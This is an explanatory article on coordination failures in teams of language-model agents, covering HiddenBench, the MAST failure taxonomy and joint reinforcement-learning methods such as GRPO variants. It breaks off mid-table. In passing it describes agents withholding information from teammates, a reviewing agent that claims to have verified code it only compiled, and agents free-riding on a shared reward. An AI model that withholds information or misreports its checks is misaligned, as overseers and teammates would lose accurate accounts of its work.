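# Coordination failure rates in trained and prompted teams of language-model agents

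## Agent teams, two ways to improve them, and how their failures are labelled

An agent team is a group of language-model instances that exchange messages or outputs while working on one task. The instances may run on the same model or different ones, and each usually has its own instructions and sees only part of the material. Developers use these teams to write software, search the web and draft documents. The Chinese company Moonshot claims that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 sub-agents. Zhang (2026) cites this figure in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* but does not treat it as verified.

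Teams of agents can have coordination failures in addition to their members' individual errors. For example, an agent may ignore a correction that another agent has just sent, or a group may settle on an answer even though one member has information that refutes it. Developers can try to reduce these failures by rewriting the agents' instructions and the code that routes their messages, or by retraining the underlying model.

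### A task that no agent can solve alone

Four agents must choose North Hill, East Town or West City as an evacuation site. They all know the same seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, where hotels stand ready with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. A driveway and some walking trails lead to North Hill, but a mudslide blocks the trails. The school at the top is usable but lacks privacy. Based on these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

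Each agent also knows one thing that the others do not. The first knows that the river stands just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. The third knows that a supply truck was heading to the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire blocks the truck. The high river is a reason to avoid the bridge only when combined with the dam release, and the truck and the fire together suggest that the tunnel is closed. That leaves North Hill, by the driveway, which no agent can work out from what it knows at the start.

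The task comes from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), which introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks with this structure. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. In a typical failure, one agent proposes East Town and mentions the volunteers, the next writes "I agree—let's choose East Town", and the group decides before anyone mentions the fire.

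On three tasks of this kind, agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, picked the right option 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% of the time after it. The same model was right 73.3% of the time when given all the facts at once, so discussion closed less than a third of the gap. Human groups were right more often than the agents both before discussion (12.5%) and after it (38.5%), but they also fell short of the 60.4% they reached with all the facts.

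Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to reason about them. On 18 tasks, they made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1 teams went from 3.7% correct to 92.6%. So in these tasks the agents could reason well enough once they had all the facts, but they had trouble sharing them.

Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1980s and call it the "hidden profile". *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling communication between agents, cites a meta-analysis of such experiments in which groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everybody knew than on facts only one member knew.

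### Prompted teams and trained teams

In a prompted team, instructions and workflow code set the roles and rules, and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) don't change. In a software team, one prompt might assign the role of programmer and another the role of tester, while the code determines who writes next and when the exchange ends. To fix the evacuation team this way, a developer could instruct the agents to list all their private information before proposing a site.

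In a trained team, developers have updated the model's weights to improve how it works with other agents. The team still has prompts and workflow code. Every commercial model goes through long training before anyone puts it in a team, but the model in a prompted team has had no further training aimed at teamwork.

This further training can be joint or solo. Joint training updates the agents on episodes in which they work together, usually with a shared reward. Solo training updates an agent on episodes in which it works alone. Developers may still place a solo-trained agent in a team, so solo training is a useful comparison for joint training. Most of the methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. Others use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations.

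Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) make the usual case for training in *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that prompts often fail to keep agents in their roles or to produce coherent coordination, and that it is unclear how to write better ones, because the underlying model was never optimised for coordination. This argument is about what prompts tend to do, and it leaves open how much a well-designed prompt or protocol could improve coordination.

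Outsiders often cannot tell whether the agents in a commercial product were trained to work as a team or only prompted to. Zhang found that, as of May 2026, Moonshot describes its agent swarm as trained by reinforcement learning, while the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explains how agents run in parallel but not whether either company trains them to coordinate. The evidence on trained teams therefore comes mostly from academic experiments, many of them with small models.

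### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

Several of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

The model first produces a group of G attempts at one problem. A checking program or a scoring model then gives each attempt i a reward, written rᵢ. The training code computes the group's mean reward, subtracts it from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. With μ for the group's mean reward and σ for its standard deviation, the result, called the advantage, has this form in *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper that applies GRPO to web search:

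$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update makes the words in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive, meaning the attempt beat the group's average, and less probable if its advantage is negative. GRPO also limits how far one update can move these probabilities, and usually penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself.

Take four attempts at a problem, of which only the first succeeds, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some programs divide by G − 1 when they compute the standard deviation, which here gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the update rule, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

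If two of the four attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. This matters for hard team problems, because a team that never succeeds can't learn from a success-or-failure reward.

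Older methods train a second network, the value model, to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO avoids this extra training by taking its baseline from the other attempts in the group. The drawback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that developers often have to sample many more attempts per prompt.

### What changes when several agents share one reward

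For the evacuation team, each of the four attempts is a whole conversation. The first conversation ends with North Hill and earns 1; the other three end elsewhere and earn 0. The arithmetic is the same, but each advantage now applies to the messages of four agents.

Liu and colleagues built this into an algorithm called MAGRPO (Multi-Agent GRPO). Each agent has its own weights and sees only its own prompt and history. After every turn the whole team receives one joint reward. For each turn t of conversation g, the training code adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation, which gives the return R, and compares this return with those of the other conversations in the group:

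$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = \frac{R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} R_t^{(g)}}{\sigma(R_t)}$$

The formula has no index for the agent. Every member of the team updates its weights with the same number.

One of their experiments shows why a developer might want that. Two small models summarise a Reddit post, one in a brief paragraph and the other at greater length. Part of the reward depends on the ratio between the two lengths and on how much vocabulary the summaries share, so neither agent can earn that part alone. The alternative is to write a separate reward for each role, which Liu and colleagues consider laborious and liable to set the agents against each other.

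A shared reward also doesn't distinguish between the agents' individual contributions. Suppose that in the winning evacuation conversation three agents disclosed their facts and the fourth wrote only "sounds good". All four receive +1.73. If one agent in a losing conversation warned about the dam and the others ignored it, its warning receives −0.58, the same as their messages. Over many conversations these errors can average out, because warnings about the dam will appear more often in the conversations that succeed. But that takes many samples, and it gives little protection against a lazy agent, one that contributes little while sharing in the team's reward.

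Some researchers reward individual messages. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) do so in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* because a final outcome provides little feedback on the value of any one message. Their agents must find the best option in a table of ratings, but each agent sees only part of the table. The table is simple enough for a program to compute the exact probability of the right option given what an agent knows. If a message raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, it removes one bit of uncertainty for each, and the sender earns credit for two bits. Repeating what everyone already knows earns nothing. One model plays all the agents (self-play), so all training updates the same set of weights.

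Mixed reward designs are common. Among the 84 works in Zhang's curated collection, which is not a census of the field, 10 use a purely shared reward and 15 combine several kinds. Only two attach a training signal to individual messages.

### The MAST taxonomy of failures

A success rate records that a team chose East Town, but not why. To explain the choice, researchers need names for the things that go wrong. The most widely used list is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025).

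Six expert annotators built the failure taxonomy from records of actual runs. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive their categories from the material rather than fixing them in advance. The annotators read about 150 conversation records from five systems, noted each problem they saw, and compared and grouped their notes until further reading turned up nothing new. To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled the same small batch of records, discussed every disagreement and rewrote the definitions that had caused it. They repeated this with fresh batches until their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The full study covers seven systems and more than 200 tasks.

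Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes in three categories. In the version of their paper published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they call the categories system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement or constraint of the task |
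| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role and acts as if it had another |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | Agents redo steps that they have already completed |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and goes back to an earlier state of the discussion |
| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop, and carry on needlessly |
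| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without good reason and progress disappears |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete information and proceeds without asking |
| | **2.3 Task derailment** | Agents drift away from the objective of the task |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that others need and does not pass it on |
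| | **2.5 Ignored other agent's input** | An agent disregards what another agent has told it or recommended |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes a different one |
| Task verification | **3.1 Premature termination** | The team stops before it has exchanged the necessary information or met its objectives |
| | **3.2 No or incomplete verification** | Nobody checks the result, or somebody checks only part of it |
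| | **3.3 Incorrect verification** | An agent checks the result, but the check is faulty and the error survives |

The four failures in bold matter most for comparing prompted and trained teams. The last, missing or incorrect verification, takes up two rows. The evacuation team could commit all four. It derails if the agents start assigning hotel rooms before they have chosen a town. It ignores input if one agent reports the dam release and the next recommends West City for its hotels. It terminates prematurely if it votes after one round, when two private facts have not yet been shared. It fails at verification if no agent checks whether the chosen route is open, or if one checks and wrongly declares the tunnel clear.

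Faulty verification is easy to overlook because the team appears to have checked its work. In one of Cemri and colleagues' cases, a team of agents wrote a chess program, and the reviewing agent confirmed only that the code compiled. It never ran the game or tested it against the rules.

MAST suits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a study of agents that work for different principals and keep private records, notes that the systems behind MAST share a workspace and a central controller. According to the study, step repetition, loss of history and conversation reset presuppose such a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. A count of zero for these modes may therefore reflect the team's design rather than how well its members behave.

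### From a conversation to a set of labels

The conversation records in Cemri and colleagues' study average more than 15,000 lines, far too long for people to label thousands of them. Cemri and colleagues therefore do most of the labelling with a judge model, a language model that assigns failure labels to each record. They prompt the judge, OpenAI's o1, with the definitions of the 14 failure modes, some worked examples and the full record. It outputs a yes or no for each mode and for whether the team completed the task. They report high agreement between the judge's labels and human labels, but this may not hold for records from other studies.

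The output is thus a row of 14 yes-or-no entries, and several of them can be yes. One of Cemri and colleagues' examples carries two labels, for ignored input and for incorrect verification. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which presents a separate taxonomy, also allows several labels per conversation because failures in practice can have several interacting causes. In the evacuation task, an agent that withholds its fact about the fire makes it easier for the others to stop early, which leaves no time for a check, so a judge could fairly mark all three failures.

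Researchers compute a failure rate from these rows, normally the percentage of conversations in which a given failure is marked at least once. If a judge finds ignored input in 30 of 100 conversations, the rate is 30%, whether each of the 30 contains one ignored message or ten. Training that cut the number of ignored messages from ten to one per conversation would therefore not change the rate. Because one conversation can show several failure modes, the rates for different modes can total more than 100%, and adding them does not give the share of conversations that went wrong.

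Successful runs in Cemri and colleagues' data also receive failure labels, since a team can repeat steps or skip a check and still reach the right answer. Training could therefore raise a team's score while some failure rates stay the same, or lower those rates without raising the score.

### Better teamwork or better members

Suppose a developer trains the evacuation team jointly, and it now picks the right site in three out of four conversations, up from one in four. The agents may have learned to volunteer private facts and ask for missing ones. Or each agent may have become a better reasoner, able to guess from the shared facts alone that a bridge or tunnel is a risky way out. The score is the same in both cases. The central question about trained teams is how much of their improvement comes from better cooperation and how much from more capable agents.

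Failure labels can help show whether joint training improved coordination or only the individual agents, but they cannot settle the question, because several MAST modes also occur in a lone agent. A single model can drift off the task, stop too early or skip its checks. If premature termination falls after joint training, the agents may have learned to wait for one another, or each may only have learned to finish what it starts. A fall in ignored input is better evidence of improved coordination, since this failure requires at least two agents, but a model that reads better will also overlook fewer messages.

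A cleaner measure is the coordination gain, the part of a team's improvement that disappears when the agents cannot communicate or were not trained together. An experimenter can estimate it by blocking messages between jointly trained agents, or by building a team from agents that had the same amount of solo training, and measuring how much of the improvement is lost. The rest of the improvement does not come from cooperation. Another comparison is best-of-N, in which N independent agents attempt the task and the experimenter counts a success if any of them succeeds. This shows how much a team might gain just from having more tries.

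The answer matters to proposals that divide a large task among many copies of a model, each handling a small piece and passing on its result. If joint training removes one of the failures in MAST while the division of work stays the same, that failure came from models that had learned to work alone. Critics of these proposals could then no longer cite it as evidence that something is always lost when work is split up. A failure that survives one training method may still be fixed by another, or by a better team structure. Cemri and colleagues lean towards better structure, comparing agent teams to human organisations, in which capable people can still fail together if the structure is bad. If the gains from training turn out to come mostly from more capable individual models, they will be little evidence that the work can be divided safely, and a single copy of the improved model might do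 nearly as well as the team.

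## The case that joint training repairs coordination

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing texts, and most later training rewards it for answering a single user. Neither task requires the model to read a teammate's message or pass on a fact that someone else needs. Supporters of joint training think this is the root cause of the coordination failures. They argue that models can act out a collaboration when told to, but can learn to cooperate well only by working with other agents.

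Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, add an argument for why training one agent at a time should fail. They describe a game in which each agent, on each turn, either works independently or collaborates, for instance by offering a partial idea that is less likely to be correct straight away. Independent work earns R_ind, and collaboration earns a smaller reward, R_col. Once the agents have made enough collaborative moves between them, each receives a larger reward, R_syn. If the partner collaborates with probability π, then in a two-turn game an agent should collaborate when

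$$(R_{syn} - R_{ind})\,\pi \;\geq\; R_{ind} - R_{col}$$

The left side is the expected benefit of reaching the larger reward, and the right side is the reward the agent gives up by collaborating now. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for R_syn, R_ind and R_col, the agent should collaborate only if its partner does so at least half the time. An agent that trains with a less cooperative partner therefore learns to work alone, which is the right choice with that partner. Two agents that learn together can avoid this outcome, because as each becomes more willing to collaborate, the other's expected reward from collaborating rises.

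In 10- and 20-turn versions of the game, a single learner tended to avoid collaboration even when its fixed partner collaborated 70% of the time. Two learners that adapted to each other collaborated much more. However, these learners were not language models, and Park and colleagues computed the joint strategies as an equilibrium of the game. The game shows that the argument is coherent, but not whether language models behave this way. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by training the same two agents separately and together.

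### Scoring messages within a conversation

GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, which becomes difficult after the first turn of a conversation. Suppose a programmer agent writes code while a tester agent writes tests for it. By the second turn, each agent's prompt contains the first draft of the program and the first tests. Four conversations about one problem produce four different drafts, so the second-turn messages respond to different prompts. A message may score well only because it followed a good draft.

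*Stronger-MAS* uses a method called AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), which compares candidate messages separately for each agent at each turn. The agent writes four candidates in response to one prompt, a program scores them, and the method computes advantages within that group of four. The conversation then continues with the best candidate. At test time each agent writes only one message per turn.

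The reward for agent i at turn t combines a team reward with a local reward for the agent's own job:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{team} + r_{t,i}^{loc}$$

Zhao and colleagues set α to 1. In the programming team, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The programmer's local reward depends mostly on the same tests, while the tester's depends on whether a known correct program passes the tests it writes. A good tester is therefore rewarded even when the programmer fails, which would not happen under a purely shared reward.

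The experiments use two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The tasks are small Sudoku puzzles, Sokoban (a game of pushing boxes onto targets), a route-finding task called Plan-Path, and six programming and mathematics benchmarks. For each task, the experiments compare a single agent with and without reinforcement learning, a prompted team, a team trained with ordinary GRPO, and two teams trained with AT-GRPO, one whose agents share a set of weights and one with separate weights for each role.

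### The Plan-Path ablation

In Plan-Path the team must find a route across a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles. A tool agent writes a Python program that prints a list of moves. A plan agent reads the program and its output, checks the moves against the map, and either adopts or corrects them. The team has up to four turns.

The ablation uses the 1.7-billion-parameter model. It does not include the prompted team, so the table below adds that team's score from the paper's main results.

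| Set-up on Plan-Path, Qwen3-1.7B | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single agent, no further training | 5.0 |
| Prompted team | 10.0 |
| One agent trained alone and tested alone | 11.0 |
| The other agent trained alone and tested alone | 14.5 |
| Both solo-trained agents combined in a team | 16.0 |
| Both agents trained jointly | 96.0 |
| Jointly trained agents with their roles swapped | 6.0 |

Putting two prompted, untrained agents in a team adds 5 points to the single agent's score. Training each agent alone first adds another 6. Training them together raises the team's score from 16.0% to 96.0%. Solo training therefore accounts for only 6 of the 86 points gained over the prompted team, or about 7%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training in a team is essential because it lets the agents develop specialised abilities and fit them together.

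This is the best single result for the view that joint training repairs coordination. It doesn't depend much on the new algorithm, since a team trained with ordinary GRPO reached 82.0% on the same task.

In Plan-Path, the plan agent's local reward depends largely on whether its move lies on a shortest path, which is a strong hint. This hint explains little of the improvement from training, because the score fell from 93.0% to 89.0% when Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with rewards only for solving the task and for valid formatting. However, those figures match the 8-billion-parameter team with shared weights, and the paper gives no such check for the smaller model.

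### Why 80 points may overstate the repair

The gain from joint training depends heavily on the size of the starting model. With 8 billion parameters, the prompted team already solves 71.0% of Plan-Path, and joint training raises this to between 93.0% and 96.0%, a gain of at most 25 points, compared with 86 for the small model. Solo training also works much better at this size, raising a single agent from 12.0% to 47.0%, compared with 5.0% to 11.0% for the small model. The paper has no score for a team of solo-trained 8-billion-parameter agents, which is needed to show how much joint training adds to a reasonably capable pair. If solo training helped both members as much as it helped the single agent, that team might come close to the jointly trained one.

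It is also unclear whether the agents mainly learned to coordinate. Zhao and colleagues read the dialogues and found that the tool agent had learned to write correct search algorithms, such as breadth-first search, which explores the grid outwards from the start until it reaches the goal. A correct search program solves Plan-Path without help, so the plan agent has little to do except copy the answer, or repair it when the program fails. They describe the plan agent's oversight as crucial, but they do not report how the jointly trained tool agent performs alone. A solo score near 96% would mean that joint training had taught one agent to program, while a score near 11% would be strong evidence of teamwork.

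The teams are also compared with single agents that lack their tools. In the planning and game tasks, one of the team's agents runs code, while the single agent chooses moves directly. The mathematics team has a code interpreter and its single-agent baseline does not. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from the tool. Joint training teaches the agents when to use it and how to format its output, and a single agent could learn both.

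The role swap is weaker evidence about communication than it appears. When the tool agent's weights play the plan agent and the reverse, the score falls from 96.0% to 6.0%. Zhao and colleagues infer that the two agents have learned distinct and complementary functions, which is probably right. But specialised agents would do badly in each other's roles however well they communicated. The gain on this task also doesn't require specialised weights. With the small model, a team that uses one set of weights for both roles also solves 96.0% of Plan-Path tasks, and swapping its roles would change nothing. A better test of communication would pair a plan agent from one training run with a tool agent from another.

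Roles can fit together even without any communication. Liu and colleagues, who developed MAGRPO, report effective cooperation in writing and coding teams trained with a joint reward. In their summarisation task, part of the reward depends on the ratio between the two summaries' lengths. A higher score on this part means the summaries fit together better, but the agents could achieve it by each settling on a standard length during training, without responding to anything the other wrote.

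### Results with the larger model

The Plan-Path ablation covers one task. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model cover more tasks and show where joint training improves a prompted team the most. The final column gives results for the AT-GRPO team with separate weights for each role.

| Task, Qwen3-8B (% correct) | Single agent | Single agent + GRPO | Prompted team | Team + ordinary GRPO | Team + AT-GRPO |
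|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-Path | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Sokoban | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Sudoku | 48.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| APPS (programming) | 30.2 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
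| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 20.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

On Sokoban, the jointly trained team scores 82 points higher than the prompted one. The gains are 0.5 to 5.1 points in programming and 0.1 on OlympiadBench. They are larger on the two AIME exams, but each exam has only 30 problems, so 10 points amounts to three problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that improvement is harder in code and mathematics because the base models had already been trained extensively on both and the problems are varied.

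Ordinary GRPO lowered the team's score on all six programming and mathematics benchmarks. On CodeContests, the score fell from 17.6% to 10.3%, below that of the untrained single agent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the comparison of messages written in different situations. Training agents together therefore does not reliably make them a better team, and supporters of joint training need to specify which training method they mean.

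### Learning to use other agents' answers

Park and colleagues offer more direct evidence about coordination. Their method, MAPoRL, trains agents to debate. Each agent first answers a question alone, then reads the other agents' answers and revises its own over two more turns. A separate model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward includes the verifier's scores for the other agents' later answers, so the agent benefits from helping them.

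The main experiments use Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with about 3.4 billion parameters, on GSM8K (school mathematics) and ANLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Training covers only the second and third turns, so the first answers always come from the original model. Trained and untrained teams can therefore be compared from the same starting accuracy, which is 67.7% on GSM8K.

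In the second turn, the untrained agents change about one in seven of their correct answers to wrong ones (9.1% of all answers), while the trained agents change about one in thirty (2.3% of all answers). The trained agents also correct 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 32% for the untrained agents. In the third turn, the untrained agents lose more correct answers than they gain, while the trained agents still make a small net gain.

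The results on ANLI are more mixed. In the second turn, right-to-wrong changes rise after training, from 7.2% to 8.6% of answers, but accuracy still improves because wrong-to-right changes rise more, from 7.6% to 12.7%. The trained agents seem to have become more likely to change their answers in both directions.

To check whether the agents had simply learned more mathematics, Park and colleagues gave the trained models the questions without discussion. On GSM8K the original model scored 60.9%, and the models trained for the second and third turns scored 60.4% and 61.1%. The skill also transferred between datasets, as agents trained to debate ANLI questions reached 72.0% on GSM8K after three turns, while untrained agents reached 64.0%.

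These results are strong evidence that training did more than add subject knowledge, but weaker evidence that it taught a social skill. In this debate, an agent sees several candidate solutions and has to produce a good one. A model could learn to do that by working with its own earlier drafts, and would then perform better in a debate without having learned anything about other agents. Testing the trained models on the question alone doesn't rule this out, because it removes the candidate solutions along with the discussion. A fairer control would give a model working alone several of its own drafts.

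Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate 1,280 successful debates selected from 12,800, and its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points in both the second and third turns. This result fits the claim that agents must learn cooperation by practising it. However, the sample was small, and other researchers have had more success with repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

How the team is organised may matter as much as its training. Zhao and colleagues report that an untrained team pairing a reasoning agent with a tool user scored 84.4% on GSM8K, compared with the 81.0% they list for trained MAPoRL agents using the same Phi-3 model. AT-GRPO training raised their team's score to 88.7%.

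### Training planners together with their assistants

Many practical systems have a main agent that plans and a sub-agent that carries out subtasks. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained such a pair to answer questions by searching the web. The main agent breaks up the question and writes the final answer, while the sub-agent searches and reads pages on request. Each has its own copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model than those in the other experiments.

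M-GRPO computes separate advantages for the two agents. Because the main agent may call its assistant any number of times, the training code randomly duplicates or drops the assistant's records until each attempt has eight. The main agent's reward depends mostly on the correct final answer. The assistant's reward is weighted 40% on the main agent's success, 50% on another model's rating of how well the assistant did the subtask, and 10% on correct formatting.

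Hong and colleagues compared three arrangements. Training both agents earned the highest rewards, followed by training only the main agent, and then by using a single agent with the search tools. On three benchmarks of web research and general assistance, training both agents also outperformed training only the main agent throughout the run. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of final scores, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

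One strength of this design is that both team arrangements start from the same checkpoint, after the agents had learned to produce valid output on easy questions. The remaining difference between the arrangements is therefore unlikely to come from formatting, but it could still come from a better assistant. Half of the assistant's reward is for the quality of its own work, and an assistant that searches better would help any main agent. The design lacks an arrangement in which the assistant trains alone on that part of the reward and then joins the trained main agent.

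*SWIRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this comparison. Its two-agent team operates a smartphone. A Navigator reads the user's request and the screen, then writes an instruction for the next step. An Interactor turns the instruction into a tap, a swipe or typed text. Both agents start from a 3-billion-parameter model and are first trained separately. Training then alternates between them, updating one while the other stays frozen.

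This alternation allows a simple test of whether practice together matters. Lu and colleagues held the total at 20 passes through the data and varied how often the agents took turns:

| Rounds of alternation | Passes per round | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 62.21 |
| 5 | 4 | 62.51 |
| 10 | 2 | 62.96 |

They conclude that coordination between agents is the main driver of improvement and that individual refinement complements it. The scores rise in the predicted order, but the whole range is 0.75 points, which is too small to support a claim about the main driver.

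In a second comparison, the team scored about 60.0 after the initial training. More separate training on the remaining data raised the score to 61.69, while alternating training on the same data raised it to 63.68. Separate training thus gained 1.7 points, nearly half of the 3.7 gained by alternating training. The corresponding share on the small model's Plan-Path tasks was 7%. Alternating training's two-point advantage may not all come from coordination, because the separately trained Navigator continued to learn by imitating examples, while the alternating one learned by reinforcement.

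The Interactor also improved at its own job. When given ready-made instructions, without the Navigator, it scored 80.24 before the alternating stage and 85.13 after it. At least some of what the agents learned together was therefore individual skill.

Replacing the Navigator with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, gave a result more favourable to joint training. Although GPT-5 is a much stronger planner, it and the Interactor scored 60.75, about three points less than the Interactor and the small Navigator that had trained with it. The Navigator may have done better because it was familiar with the Interactor, or because it had practised phone tasks, which GPT-5 did not do in this experiment.

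### Failures repaired in single examples

None of these four papers counts failures by category before and after training. They measure task scores and rewards, and the nearest thing to a failure rate is the share of right answers that Park and colleagues' agents abandon. That share measures one kind of bad response to other agents' messages. It doesn't show whether the agents ignored a correct argument, stopped too early or failed to check a result. There are only a few examples of those failures.

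The clearest example comes from Sokoban. Before training, the tool agent correctly works out the path that a box should take, but the plan agent follows that path itself and runs into a wall. After training, the plan agent walks round behind the box and pushes it. Zhao and colleagues present this as the plan agent learning what the tool agent's message means. MAST has no category that exactly fits a message an agent reads but misunderstands, so a judge model using it might have missed the repair. The plan agent may equally have learned how Sokoban works, which it would need to know with any partner.

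In another example, a tester leaves out the expected result of a test or puts it in the wrong format. After training, it supplies both the test and its expected result correctly. This helps the programmer, but the tester has only learned to follow its own instructions.

Hong and colleagues describe a main agent that learns to delegate. In one example, its team must find where the US Geological Survey recorded the fish from *Finding Nemo* as a non-native species before 2020. Before training, the main agent does not tell its assistant that the fish became invasive after owners released them, and the team gives the wrong zip code. After training, the main agent includes this detail and the team answers correctly. In MAST's terms, this could be a repaired case of information withholding. But the earlier request already included the species, the source and the cut-off date, and unlike the later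 request, it asked for zip codes. One pair of transcripts cannot show that the added detail led to the correct answer.

Another measure that covers many conversations is the average number of turns needed to solve a task, which fell during training for Zhao and colleagues' programming and mathematics teams. These teams stop when the two agents' results agree, and the researchers call the drop direct evidence of closer alignment between the agents. But two agents that each get the answer right more often will also agree sooner, even if neither has become better at using the other's messages.

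## The case that the gains come from stronger individual agents

Joint training may have raised the Plan-Path score mainly by teaching the tool agent to program. Sceptics can build a general argument on this possibility:

1. A single weak agent can produce many of the failures that MAST lists as failures of a team.
2. Reinforcement learning strengthens agents that have never worked with a partner, and it can reduce these same failures.
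3. A higher team score or a lower failure rate therefore does not, by itself, show that the agents coordinate better.

This conclusion is compatible with large gains in coordination, but demonstrating them requires evidence that stronger individual agents alone could not explain. A bolder version of the argument is that most of the gains come from stronger individuals. Supporting it would require measuring how much individual ability and coordination each contribute.

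### Many failure labels for one agent

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used MAST to label 310 runs, across three models, of an agent that had no teammates. The agent worked on ITBench, a set of IT tasks in which it must find the cause of a fault by reading alerts, logs and measurements. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as one language model, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Recall here is roughly the share of the true causes that the agent named.

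| Model | Runs | Mean recall (%) | Different failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5 | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4 | 5.3 |

The weakest model's failed runs each showed more than five MAST failure modes on average, although the agent worked alone. MAST classifies some of these modes as inter-agent misalignment. About a quarter of Kimi-K2's failed runs included task derailment, often because the agent met a small tool error and began debugging its own scripts instead of investigating the fault. In 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs, the agent's actions did not match its reasoning.

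One mistake can also lead to several failure labels. Sebin and colleagues describe runs in which an early mismatch between reasoning and action led the agent to depart from the task's requirements and then derail completely. Training that prevented the first mistake would lower all three failure rates.

The three models come from different developers and differ in more than ability, so the table does not isolate the effect of ability. It does show that a lone agent can commit many of the failures in MAST. *TRACE*, a taxonomy drawn from about 10,000 agent runs, links failures in planning, monitoring and judging outcomes to skills that an individual agent lacks.

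### Which failures need a partner

The 14 MAST failure modes fall into three groups according to whether an agent needs a partner to commit them. The examples below come from an imagined investigation of a server fault.

| Who can commit it | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A lone agent | 1.1 Disobey task specification | It names five causes when the instructions allow three |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | It searches the same unchanged log again |
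| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | It forgets which alert it set out to explain |
| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | It has found the cause but keeps investigating |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | It starts improving its own scripts |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | It decides to inspect the database and inspects the web server |
| | 3.1 Premature termination | It reports a cause after reading one of four logs |
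| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | It never checks whether the suspected cause came before the fault |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | It checks the timing against the wrong day's log |
| A lone agent with an assigned role or a user | 1.2 Disobey role specification | Its role is only to diagnose, but it starts making repairs |
| | 2.1 Conversation reset | It greets the user again and starts from the beginning |
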